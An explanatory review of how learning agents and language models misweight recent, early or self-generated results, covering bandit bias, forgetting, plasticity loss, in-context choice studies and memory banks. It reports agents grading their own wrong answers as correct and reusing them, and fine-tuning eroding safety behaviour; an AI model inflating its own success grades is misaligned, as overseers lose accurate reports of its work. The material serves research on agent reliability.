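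Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. An agent that overrates a method uses it again and discovers the error, but it avoids a method it underrates and so learns nothing more about it. Denrell and March show that repeating what has worked therefore biases learners against options that at first look worse than they are, particularly risky and unfamiliar ones.

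Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that the bias persists even if the learner takes fewer samples of an option that looks inferior instead of avoiding it completely. Denrell also finds that updating by Bayes' rule does not fully remove the bias, since most learners who do so still end up underestimating an option's value.

A large step size makes the effect worse. Imagine that the coding agent can rewrite a function, which succeeds 60% of the time, or hand the bug to a person, which always earns 0.4. It starts with correct estimates and always takes the option with the higher estimate. With α = 0.2, two straight failures lower its estimate of rewriting from 0.6 to 0.38. It then hands over every bug, so the estimate never recovers. The first two attempts both fail 16% of the time. With α = 0.05, it would take eight straight failures to bring the estimate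 below 0.4, and the first eight attempts all fail less than 0.1% of the time. This agrees with Denrell and March's finding that slower adaptation reduces the bias, though they add that slow learners also persist longer with options that really are poor.

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved a general version for plain averages in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*. If we fix an option and a time in advance, the option's average at that time is, in expectation, no higher than its true mean. The result requires that a better record never makes an option less likely to be chosen, and that when the algorithm passes over an option, that option's record doesn't affect which of the others it picks. Many common bandit algorithms meet both conditions.

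Exploration limits the harm from biased estimates. In simulations by Nie and colleagues, the bias in the best option's estimate levelled off below zero when the agent always chose the option with the highest average, but soon vanished with lil'UCB, a relative of upper-confidence-bound algorithms. Estimates of the weaker options could stay too low for a long time, but this does little harm as long as those options really are worse.

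Developers could easily miss this bias in their logs. If they pooled the results of thousands of agents that each tried the 50% method once or twice, they would find a success rate of 50%. Agents that succeed on their first try contribute two results each and the others only one, which exactly offsets the low success rates in individual records. The average agent's estimate is still too low, because each agent learns only from its own results.

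### Which way the error goes

So selection pushes estimates up and avoidance pushes them down, and most agents do both. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, by Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), separates three decisions that can depend on earlier results. An option's average is biased downwards if good results for that option lead the agent to sample it more. The average is biased upwards if good results make the agent stop collecting data sooner, or make it more likely to select that option at the end and report its average. Each of these statements assumes that the other two decisions do not depend on the results.

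For an option fixed in advance, they give an exact formula:

bias = −Cov(average, N) / E[N]

Here N is the number of times the agent tries the option, E[N] is its expected value, and the covariance is positive when higher averages occur with more trials. For the 50% method, the covariance is 0.1875 and E[N] is 1.5, so the bias is −0.125, which equals 0.375 − 0.5.

Stopping rules can reverse the sign of the bias. If the coding agent tests a new method until its first success and then records the success rate so far, a method that works 60% of the time will get an average rating of about 77%. The rating is too high, even though the agent has recorded every failure, because the agent always stops on a success.

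Three trials are enough to produce estimates that are too low and estimates that are too high. Suppose an agent has two methods that each work 60% of the time. It tries each one once, then gives the third trial to the one that did better, or to the first method if they tie. By a formula from Nie and colleagues, the observed success rate averages 0.53 for the first method and 0.55 for the second, both too low. Yet the higher of the two observed rates averages 0.79. The agent's estimate for a particular method will therefore be too low on average, while its estimate for whichever method looks best will on average be far too high.

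When all three decisions depend on the results, the overall bias can be upward or downward, and its direction must be worked out for each algorithm. Shin and colleagues did this for a version of lil'UCB that searches for the best option, stops once it has tried one option far more often than all the others combined, and reports that option. They proved that the reported average is always biased upwards. In their simulations, the bias was larger when the options were further apart, because the search ended sooner and the average rested on fewer results. They left open whether the same is true of other algorithms for finding the best option.

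These theorems cover plain averages of options whose payoffs stay the same. They don't directly cover constant-step estimates or changing tasks, but the calculations for the coding agent show that the two mechanisms still operate there.

A deployed agent tends to overrate the method it currently prefers and underrate the methods it has dropped, so the gap between them looks wider than it is. If the agent keeps a plain average and its work stays the same, further use will make its estimate for the preferred method accurate, but its estimate for a method it no longer tries will stay wrong. The agent can therefore keep using an inferior method that it no longer overrates, because it still underrates a better one.

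## Do neural networks favour what they learned last?

Often they do, though the opposite also happens. A network that trains on a changing stream of data usually gets worse at its older tasks, and a classifier that learns its categories in sequence tends to over-predict the newest ones. But some reinforcement-learning agents keep relying too heavily on their earliest data, and some networks become less able to learn from new data the longer they train.

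### How new training overwrites old skills

An agent that keeps a separate value estimate for each method can practise rewriting without changing its estimate of patching, but a neural network uses the same weights for many tasks. Gradient training moves each weight in the direction that reduces error on the current examples. If those examples all come from a new task, the update doesn't account for error on older tasks and can make that error worse. Researchers call the resulting loss of older skills catastrophic forgetting.

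A network with two weights is enough to show the effect. Suppose its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The old task has the input (1, 1) and the correct output 1, which the weights 0.5 and 0.5 produce. The new task has the input (1, 0) and the correct output 0. Training on the new task alone moves w₁ to 0 and leaves w₂ at 0.5, so the output on the old task falls from 1 to 0.5. The weights 0 and 1 would solve both tasks, and training on both together would find them.

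An agent can forget an old method without overrating a new one. If training on rewrites lowers the success rate of the coding agent's patches from 60% to 40%, and the agent's estimate of that rate falls to match, the estimate is still correct. Either fault can make the agent rewrite more often, but a developer can tell them apart. The agent has forgotten if it does worse on old tasks than an earlier checkpoint, and it is overrating a method if its predicted success rate is higher than the measured one. Overrating may also lead to forgetting, because an agent that overrates rewriting, and so trains on little else, may get worse at patching until rewriting really is its best method.

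### Classifiers that prefer their newest categories

In class-incremental learning, a network learns groups of image categories one after another and must then choose among all of them. *Class-incremental learning* (Masana, Liu and colleagues, 2020) lists several causes of forgetting in this setting, including task-recency bias, the tendency to assign images to the most recently learned categories.

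Much of this bias arises in the network's final layer, which gives each category a score. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Each training image raises the correct category's score and lowers the others, with larger reductions for categories that received more probability. Once an old category disappears from the data, training only pushes its score down. Masana and colleagues found that the final layer had larger weights and higher biases for the newest categories, even in a method that kept 2,000 old images. They also found that networks with no stored images forgot much less if training left the old categories out of the softmax, which stops the downward push.

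Wu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Large Scale Incremental Learning*, measured how much of the damage lies in that layer. They trained a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, in five successive groups of 20 categories, while storing 2,000 old images in total. By the last group, the network had 25 images of each old category and 500 of each new one. If a picture looked equally like an old category and a new one, a classifier that matched these proportions would give the new one a probability of 500/525, or 95%.

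The network's final accuracy was 40.34%. Wu and colleagues then froze everything except the final layer and retrained that layer on all the original images, which raised accuracy to 60.93%. The earlier layers therefore still held much of the information needed to recognise the old categories. A far cheaper correction replaced each new category's score o with

αo + β

and fitted the two numbers α and β on a small, balanced set of held-out images. Accuracy rose to 56.69%, which closes about four-fifths of the gap. In the example of the ambiguous picture, setting α to 1 and β to −3.0 (minus the logarithm of 20) would bring the 95% back to 50%.

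Task-recency bias resembles recency-driven inflation because the network gives recent categories too much probability. But in task-recency bias, a category gains probability by appearing often, whether or not the network has classified it correctly, and the classifier doesn't choose its own data. The experiment is evidence about how recent data skews outputs, but not about goals.

### What a replay buffer does

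Replay means storing old examples in a buffer and mixing them into later training. Its effect depends heavily on the buffer's size. *Class-incremental Learning using a Sequence of Partial Implicitly Regularized Classifiers* (2021) reports results for replay combined with Wu's correction on CIFAR-100 split into ten groups. Final accuracy was 42% with 500 stored images, 49% with 1,000 and 55% with 2,000.

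A fixed-size buffer also represents each category less well as categories accumulate. In Wu's experiment, the buffer held 100 images of each old category when the second group arrived and 25 when the fifth did. A buffer that grows with the number of categories avoids this but needs more storage.

The way training examples are drawn from the buffer also matters. At the last stage of Wu's experiment, the buffer held 2,000 old images and the new group supplied 10,000. If training draws at random from the combined pool, the old categories make up four-fifths of all categories but provide only a sixth of the examples. Drawing equal numbers from old and new categories helps considerably, according to Masana and colleagues, but training repeatedly on a few stored images can make the network overfit to them. The choice of stored images made less difference in Wu's experiment, where images close to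 their category's average gave 56.69% and a random selection gave 55.55%.

Replay suits language models because it changes only the data. *MSSR* (2026) contrasts it with methods that protect important weights, which must reliably estimate the importance of billions of weights. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a simplified model whose behaviour is a mixture of old and new. In this model, supervised training on new data alone drives the share of old behaviour to zero in the long run. If a fraction λ of the training data is old, the old behaviour keeps a share of λ.

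### Words that drop out of the data

Developers who adapt someone else's language model often have none of its original training data to replay. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, studied this case by continuing to train existing models on new text such as Korean, computer code or mathematics. A language model's final layer holds a row of numbers, called an output embedding, for each token (a word or part of a word). Every training step pushes down the scores of tokens missing from the new text, as it did for the old image categories.

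These pushes are tiny, but the usual optimiser, Adam, enlarges them. It divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients, so a weight whose gradient g always points the same way moves by roughly

g/(g + ε)

of a full step, where ε is a small constant. With the default ε of 10⁻⁸, a gradient of only 10⁻⁶ produces 99% of a full step. Raising ε to 10⁻⁴ cuts this to 1%, while a gradient of 10⁻³ still produces 91%.

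Han and colleagues raised ε for the final layer alone. In seven of eight settings, with models of up to 12 billion parameters, this removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting without harming learning on the new text. The exception was a small model that had collapsed during training. They could also predict which new text would make a given model forget more, using the share of the old text's vocabulary that was rare in the new text. For one model, this share was 34% for mathematics, 56% for code and 63% for Korean, and the model's average error on old text rose by 0.04, 0.08 and 0.66 nats per token respectively.

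Correcting the affected embeddings after training recovered less than 5% of what the models had lost. A developer therefore can't assume that recency bias will be as easy to remove from a language model as it was from Wu's classifier, where two numbers were enough to undo most of it after training. The final layer mattered much less when the new data used familiar vocabulary, as with English instructions. More of the forgetting then came from changes deeper in the network, and preventing those changes also slowed new learning.

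### Agents that stay with their earliest data

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found the reverse problem, a tendency to overfit early experience that they call the primacy bias. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to run using Soft Actor-Critic. In one condition, they paused after the first 100 experiences, updated the agent 100,000 times on those alone, then resumed normal training. Almost a million new experiences later, the agent had still not recovered.

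A second experiment tested whether such agents perform poorly just because they collect bad data. An agent that made nine updates per step performed poorly, so the researchers gave its replay buffer to a newly initialised copy. The copy learned quickly and approached the best achievable performance. The data were good enough, but the first agent's network could no longer learn from them.

Replay can contribute to a bias towards early experience. If a buffer keeps everything and training draws one experience from it uniformly at random after each step, then after T steps the agent has trained on its nth experience about ln(T/n) times. After a million steps, it has trained about nine times on the 100th experience and 0.7 times on the 500,000th, because the earlier one has been in the buffer for more draws. A buffer that discards its oldest contents gives later experiences roughly equal use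 before dropping them.

Nikishin and colleagues' remedy was to reset part or all of the agent's network at intervals while keeping the buffer. Each of three algorithms did better with resets:

| Algorithm and test | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| Soft Actor-Critic, simulated robots | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, simulated robots seen as images | 569 | 762 |

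The scores are averages over the middle half of results, and the Atari games use a different scale from the robots. DrQ kept only its latest 100,000 experiences and still gained from resets, so the uneven use of early data cannot be the whole cause. Resets helped most when the agent made many updates per step, and at 32 updates per step they more than doubled Soft Actor-Critic's score. In some runs, agents whose value estimates had grown out of control recovered after a reset. But performance drops briefly after each reset, which could be a problem for a deployed agent. Deleting the stored experiences at the same time made results much worse.

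### Networks that stop learning

A network may also become bad at learning anything new, regardless of what it still remembers. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a sequence of thousands of similarly difficult tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of photograph apart. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a simple linear model, and some did worse.

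The same thing happened to an agent controlling a simulated ant, trained with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. When the floor's friction changed every two million steps, the agent adapted less well with each change. With constant friction, its performance improved for about three million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed every episode. Most units in its network had become dormant. The collapse can happen even in an unchanging environment because an agent's data change whenever its policy does.

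Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, resets a very small number of the least-used units as training goes on. In one image experiment, it replaced about one unit in the last hidden layer every 200 updates. It preserved the ability to learn in the image tasks and, together with a penalty on large weights, in the ant task. Dohare and colleagues did not test large language models because a systematic study would have cost too much. They also note that plasticity loss may not occur over a small number of tasks.

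*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an earlier version of the work, suggests that the primacy bias may be one form of this problem. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, reports that researchers have moved from early overfitting as an explanation to measurable changes such as dead units and growing weights. Under either explanation, a deployed agent would respond too little to new results, including successes.

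### Learning from the model's own answers

Developers mainly use two methods to train existing language models further. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce answers supplied from outside. Reinforcement learning has the model produce its own answers and makes the rewarded ones more likely. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. The study trained dozens of versions with different settings and tested each on the new task and on unrelated older ones. When the two methods did similarly well on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved the older skills much better.

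Forgetting tracked the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on the new task. In a small image experiment, a curve based on this divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how far the weights had moved. In the language models, it accounted for 71%.

On-policy data are one possible explanation. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in style A 30% of the time, correctly in style B 10% of the time, and wrongly otherwise. In the ideal case, rewarding correct answers removes the wrong ones and keeps the ratio of A to B, so the model answers in style A 75% of the time and in style B 25% of the time. The KL divergence of the new policy from the old one is then 0.92. Supervised training on examples that are all in style B would reach the same accuracy with a divergence of 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues proved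 that keeping the ratio gives the smallest possible divergence for a policy that is always correct, and that reinforcement learning reaches this policy under certain conditions.

They also tested whether another feature of reinforcement learning, such as training against wrong answers, explained the benefit. An on-policy method that ignored wrong answers preserved old skills about as well as the full algorithm. A method that penalised wrong answers but used outside data did about as badly as supervised fine-tuning. In the small image experiment, supervised training on labels chosen to minimise the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

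In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same advantage in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters, and it mostly persisted without an explicit penalty on KL divergence. Supervised training on answers from the original model was not enough to prevent forgetting, but generating new answers before each pass through the data reduced it substantially. A lower learning rate also reduced forgetting in supervised training, but the model learned less of the new task. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise reports that reinforcement learning caused negligible loss of instruction-following in another family of models.

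Reinforcement learning does not always forget less than supervised training, however. Chen, Razin and colleagues also simulated a policy with a single peak, which had to move from old behaviour to new. The supervised objective lost 0.64 of the overlap with the old behaviour, and the reinforcement-learning objective lost 0.70. Reinforcement learning lost less when the policy had separate peaks for old and new behaviour, which they consider closer to a real language model. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) questions one such theoretical comparison because the supervised target contained only new behaviour while the reinforcement-learning target included the old. Part of the difference in forgetting may then come from the targets.

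In later work, KL divergence has predicted forgetting less reliably. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that a larger divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less on another, although each correlation rested on only six models. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning forgot less than supervised fine-tuning despite a larger divergence from the original model. They studied a single 3-billion-parameter model and measured the divergence on the older tasks, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues had measured it on the new one. They also started reinforcement learning from the supervised model, so the two methods had different starting points.

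Measuring the divergence on the older tasks themselves gives a firmer guarantee. *TMS* (2026) proves that the average score on a set of tasks, each scored from 0 to 1, cannot change by more than the average of √(2 · KL) on those tasks. This guarantee is weak unless the divergence is very small, because a KL divergence of 0.02 on every task still allows a change of up to 20 percentage points. No similar theorem covers divergence on the new task alone.

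Neural networks can also lose behaviour they learned in safety training. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned models on school mathematics with settings that ranged from mild to aggressive. Safety and helpfulness scores fell as the models diverged further from the originals, though less in larger models. Nothing in the mathematics data rewarded unsafe behaviour, so an agent's conduct can get worse even if none of its recent successes favoured the change.

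### Which data dominate

Wu's and Dohare's teams both used CIFAR-100 but got different results. In Wu's experiment, few images of the old categories were left, and the newest categories dominated. Dohare's team trained on every image of every category introduced so far, and found no correlation between accuracy on a category and when it was introduced. The experiments differed in other ways, but the contrast suggests that recency bias comes largely from having little old data, rather than from the order of learning.

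A neural network tends to favour what it learned last when old examples are missing or rare, particularly if the learning rate is high or the training data contain outside answers unlike the model's own. It tends to favour early data instead when it trains many times on a small first sample and then continues from the same weights. Very long training can also leave a network unable to learn much from new data, even when there is plenty of it.

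Behdin and colleagues describe Cursor Tab, a code-completion system that handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from whether users accept its suggestions. Its training method needs data from the current version, so the developers discard older data after each update and collect a new batch every 1.5 to 2 hours. Discarding old data favours recent results, but learning from the model's own suggestions should limit forgetting. Shenfeld's team trained on one new task at a time, so their results don't show whether small changes add up to a large one over thousands of such updates.

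## Do language models overreact to the latest results in their context?

A language model agent can react to its latest results without being retrained, because it reads a record of them before each new action. Older models often relied heavily on the last result. Current models barely did so in the best-controlled recent test, though that test gave them a long record of results. Fewer tests have measured confidence, and they don't show that a winning streak makes a model overestimate its chances of success.

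### Learning with fixed weights

A language model computes the probabilities of its next words from all the text in its prompt. If a coding agent rewrites a function and the user keeps the edit, the prompt for the next step includes both facts. This can change the probability of another rewrite, even though the model's weights stay the same. Researchers call this in-context learning. No programmer sets a step size for it, so we can only find out how much the latest result counts by observing what the model does.

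The change becomes recency-driven drift only if the agent saves its conclusions or a developer trains on the session.

### Following the last winner

Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, gave GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and 110 people four tasks, each a choice between two options repeated for 100 rounds. After every round, the player saw the payoffs from both options. In the chat version, earlier results stayed in the conversation, while in the list version each new prompt repeated the full history.

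They then compared the choices with three simple rules. One picks whichever option paid more in the last round. Another, win-stay-lose-shift, repeats a choice that has just brought a gain and otherwise switches. The remaining rule picks the option with the higher average so far. The table shows how often each rule matched the actual choices, averaged over the four tasks:

| Player | Last round's winner | Win-stay-lose-shift | Best average so far |
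|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, list | 84% | 62% | 67% |
| Gemini, chat | 91% | 76% | 57% |
| GPT-4o mini, list | 82% | 71% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini, chat | 78% | 88% | 51% |
| People | 67% | 50% | 65% |

Some of this agreement would occur even if a player ignored the results. In one task, option A always paid nothing, while B gained 1 nine times in ten and otherwise lost 10, so always picking B would match the last-round rule about 90% of the time. A cleaner test is the task in which exactly one option paid each round, either 6 from A or 9 from B with equal odds, because always picking B would match the rule only half the time. In that task, both models matched the rule in 100% of their choices in the chat version, and in 87% and 88% in the list version. People matched it in 58%. Following the last winner earns an average of 3.75 per round in this task, compared with 4.5 for always choosing B.

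In another task, A always paid nothing, and B usually lost 1 but paid 10 a tenth of the time. The round after one of these rare gains is the experiment's closest test of a reaction to success, because the gain is large and due entirely to luck, and it doesn't make another gain more likely. The models chose B very often in that round, but the effect had almost disappeared one round later. By contrast, people who had just won 10 with B chose it again only 33% of the time, compared with 52% after losing 1.

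A plain average would change less after each gain, and the change would last longer. If B had paid 10 in five of the first 50 rounds and lost 1 in the rest, its average would be 0.10. Another gain would raise this to 0.29, and a loss in the next round would lower it only to 0.27. B was slightly the better option, but Gemini chose it in only 14% to 16% of rounds. Its short memory made it overreact to each gain and still underuse B.

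GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash date from 2024. Horowitz and Plonsky required one-letter answers, so the models could not work out an average in writing before choosing, even when the list in the prompt contained everything needed to calculate it.

### Early results, and time to reason

Language models can also give too much weight to early results. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model on two options with equal chances of reward. The models almost always tried the same option first, and early wins made them keep choosing it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that an opponent's first and last moves in a repeated game were the easiest to recover from the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B, and the middle moves were the hardest. This pattern is consistent with a model that overweights the start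 and end of its history, although information that researchers can recover from a model's activity does not necessarily affect its choices.

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, measured both tendencies with a single number. Their players sampled four buttons for between 2 and 15 rounds. One button lit up red 90% of the time and the others 50%, and the player finally had to say which was the odd one out. The researchers fitted a parameter β to each player's choices. When β is positive, evidence from k rounds ago has the weight

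exp(−βk)

so newer evidence counts for more. With β = 0.22, it fades as fast as under a constant step size of 0.2. When β is zero, all evidence counts equally, and when β is negative the earliest evidence counts most.

Some models at both extremes played poorly. Extended reasoning, in which a model writes out long working before it answers, generally moved β closer to zero. Given the evidence GPT-5 had gathered after 15 rounds, its final choice had on average a 52% probability of being right without extended reasoning and 80% with it. Across eight models, extended reasoning recovered 10.9 percentage points of the success rate lost through poor use of evidence, and 3.0 points lost through poor choice of which buttons to sample. A strong recency effect in a model that must answer at once may therefore not carry over to an agent that reasons before acting.

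In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested 11 current models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on choices closer to an agent's work. Each of 256 scenarios described a routine job and two tools that could do it. A log of at least 180 past runs per tool showed that one succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. The prompt also reported the latest run, whose outcome Nakayashiki had assigned. The model then chose a tool for the next run.

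In the control condition, which added only an irrelevant fact, the latest outcome made almost no difference. Models picked the worse tool 0.3% of the time after it had just succeeded by luck and 0.1% after it had failed. When the better tool had just failed by chance, they switched to the worse one 0.4% of the time, and nearly all of those switches came from Qwen 3.8 Max. A lesson the model had written about the failure had a much larger effect, which matters for agents with a memory bank.

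The control result is good evidence that current models can give one lucky outcome appropriate weight. But the log already included the counts, whereas the models Horowitz and Plonsky tested had to summarise up to 99 separate rounds. An agent in a long session usually has only the raw results. Nakayashiki also varied only one outcome, so the experiment doesn't show how the models would respond to ten lucky successes in a row.

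### Learning more from wins than from losses

Two studies tested whether language models learn more from wins than from losses, as people do, which would inflate their estimates. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (*In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, 2024) tested Claude v1.3 on pairs of slot machines in four imaginary casinos, with 24 visits to each casino. They fitted a learning model with separate step sizes and found values of 0.87 for results above expectation and 0.10 for results below it.

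Taken literally, these numbers would severely inflate estimates, to around 74% for a machine that pays out 25% of the time and around 96% for one that pays out 75% of the time. Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, found a smaller asymmetry in four other models, including GPT-4. Those models' step sizes averaged 0.48 for results that confirmed a choice and 0.17 for results that contradicted it, which would put the estimate for the 25% machine at about 49%.

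The asymmetry depends on who made the choice. When Schubert and colleagues also showed what the machine Claude had not chosen would have paid, Claude learned more from that machine's losses than from its wins. When the prompt attributed the choices to someone else, the asymmetry disappeared. The pattern resembles confirmation bias, in which people give more weight to evidence that supports what they have already done.

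This asymmetry may not be a fault. Schubert and colleagues trained small networks to maximize reward in similar tasks, and the networks developed the same asymmetries. An asymmetric rule can therefore lead to good choices, even though it inflates the estimates used to make them.

These step sizes also may not reflect what a model believes, because the researchers inferred them from its choices. Hayes and colleagues point out that a model that tends to repeat its choices will look much like one that ignores failures. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) show in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* how strong the tendency to repeat can be. They gave Gemma 2 models histories in which one action appeared up to 100 extra times. The 2-billion-parameter version chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, regardless of its rewards, while the 27-billion-parameter version did so 14% of the time.

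The larger model instead explored too little. In bandit problems with ten options and 50 rounds, it tried only 65% of the options on average, and it rarely tried a new one after the first ten rounds. With 20 options, it tried 45%. When the models couldn't write out their reasoning first, they tried about a quarter of the ten options. Schmied and colleagues call this greediness, because the models settled on the best of the few options they had seen.

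### Choosing a winner without overrating it

A model's choices show which option it ranks first, but not how much better it thinks that option is. A coding agent that estimates a 51% success rate for rewriting and 50% for patching could rewrite every time without overrating either. To detect inflated confidence, experimenters have to ask the model for a probability and compare it with the results.

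*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) offered models a series of nine programming contracts. Before each one, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. The prompt included every earlier contract and the outcomes of those the model had accepted. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve exactly half of them, which meant accepting every contract would earn nothing on average.

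Some models learned from this experience. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the time, and its profits rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates, and its expected profit stayed near zero. Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. Even the models that improved remained overconfident, with average estimates above 50% on the ninth contract.

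The improvement came mainly from caution. Sonnet 3.5 lowered its stated confidence only modestly, but because it was averse to risk, this made it decline many more contracts. It didn't get better at telling which tasks it could solve. Across models, decisions closely followed stated confidence, so the stated values appear to reflect something that affects behaviour. An inflated estimate would then lead an agent to take on work it should refuse.

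In this experiment, a mixture of successes and failures lowered models' confidence or left it roughly unchanged, which is evidence against the idea that experience generally inflates confidence. But Barkan and colleagues instructed the models to consider past failures especially carefully and treat them as signs of overconfidence, a warning that a deployed agent may not get. They also prevented the models from reasoning before giving an estimate, because otherwise a model could have solved the task first.

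### Confidence that rises without a win

Confidence can also rise before the final result is known. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues had ten models repair real software and asked for a new confidence estimate after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on repairs that eventually succeeded and more slowly on those that failed. Models that reasoned at length were no better calibrated than the others.

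Debates provide a more tightly controlled case. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, staged 60 debates among ten models. After each of three speeches, both sides privately stated their chance of winning. Only one side can win, so the two probabilities should average 50%. Instead, they averaged 72.9% after the opening speeches and rose to 83.3% after the closing ones. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished by giving themselves at least a 75% chance of winning.

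Prasad and Nguyen also had models debate copies of themselves, which rules out any real difference in skill. Average confidence still rose, from 64.1% to 75.2%. When the models were also told that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their average confidence rose from 50.0% to 57.1%.

Nobody told the debaters that they had won or lost anything, so the increase in confidence can't be a reaction to success. It may have come from each model rereading its own arguments. An agent whose confidence rises during a run of successes might therefore have become just as confident without them, so an experiment on drift needs a comparison group that works for just as long but gets different results.

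### The missing test of a winning streak

Gambling experiments come closer to testing streaks. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, had six older models play a slot machine that lost money on average. When the models could set their own bets, the share of their money they bet rose by 28% after one win and by 58% after one loss. The escalation continued over streaks of up to five. If bet size measured confidence, losses would seem to have raised it more than wins did.

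These figures overstate both reactions. A player who keeps betting $10 stakes a larger share of the balance as it shrinks, and this alone accounted for a 10% rise after a loss. Lee and colleagues also counted every reduction as zero, so bets that varied at random would still show an average increase. A player may also raise the stake after a loss to try to win the money back, without changing its estimate of the odds.

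In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 reacted more like the overconfident investor. When it played a character who was neither rich nor poor, it bet about $30 after two or more wins and $25 after losses. Its bets as a poor character stayed low and steady. But a player who has just won twice also has more money, so part of the $5 difference could come from the larger balance.

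*Confidence Freeze* (2026), an experiment on people, suggests a better design. Participants who had many early successes later responded less to runs of losses, and their odds of getting locked into a choice were about twice those of a control group. In a similar test on language models, researchers could assign early successes or failures at random, then ask the model for its probability of success before each later attempt.

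Overreaction to recent results could be tested by changing the order of an agent's successes and failures while keeping the totals fixed. After four successes and four failures on tasks whose difficulty doesn't change over time, the agent's estimate of its chances should be the same whether the successes came first or last. Higher confidence when they came last would be direct evidence of recency weighting. Rising confidence after a streak would not be enough to show an overreaction, because some increase is justified. By a standard rule for estimating unknown rates, an agent that starts out knowing nothing about its chances should put them at 80% after three successes in three attempts.

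Barkan and colleagues may already have suitable data. They used all 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable contracts, and in 140 of these the first eight contracts included four of each. They did not report confidence by order. An analysis would have to use the outcomes each model saw, because a model sees a result only for contracts it accepts. Repeating the experiment with current models, no warning about overconfidence, and tasks too long to solve before giving an estimate would bring it closer to the conditions in which deployed agents work.

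## What goes wrong when agents learn from memories they wrote themselves?

A memory bank usually makes an agent better at its work, but it also carries mistakes into later tasks. Agents often grade their own wrong answers as correct and then reuse them. In tests, they also drew false lessons from bad luck and kept using a previously successful method after the tool it relied on had changed. Of these problems, only the reuse of wrong answers resembles recent successes inflating an estimate, and many of those successes are wrong answers graded as correct. The experiments measured grades, choices and task success, not goals, though stored experience can also weaken an agent's safety behaviour.

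### The memory loop

With a memory bank, the coding agent might go through these steps:

1. It receives a bug report, rewrites the function and finishes.
2. It grades the result, or another model does.
3. It stores the episode with its grade. Some agents keep the full record of their actions, some keep only a short lesson, and some keep both.
4. When a similar bug report arrives, it retrieves a few stored items and adds them to its prompt.
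5. It acts with those items in view, then grades and stores the new episode too.

The grade works as a reward because it affects which memories the agent reuses and how much it relies on them. In a benchmark, the grade can come from an answer key. A deployed agent rarely has one when it writes to memory, so a language model has to judge whether the work looks right. A wrong edit that looks right then enters the memory bank as a success. Later edits that use it as an example may repeat the mistake, and they enter the bank as well.

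### Wrong answers with good grades

*Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models approve their own wrong answers. On factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 graded 31% of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 41% and GPT-5.4-mini 54%. In a separate test, an agent that wrote database queries approved 90% of its correct queries, but also 76% of its wrong ones.

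Inflated grades can give wrong memories more influence through retrieval. Suppose the agent retrieves a memory with stored score Q with a probability proportional to e^(Q/T), where a lower temperature T means a stronger preference for high scores. With honest grades, correct memories have a score of 1 and wrong ones a score of 0. If self-grading raises the wrong ones to b, their share of retrievals grows by a factor of at most

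e^(b/T)

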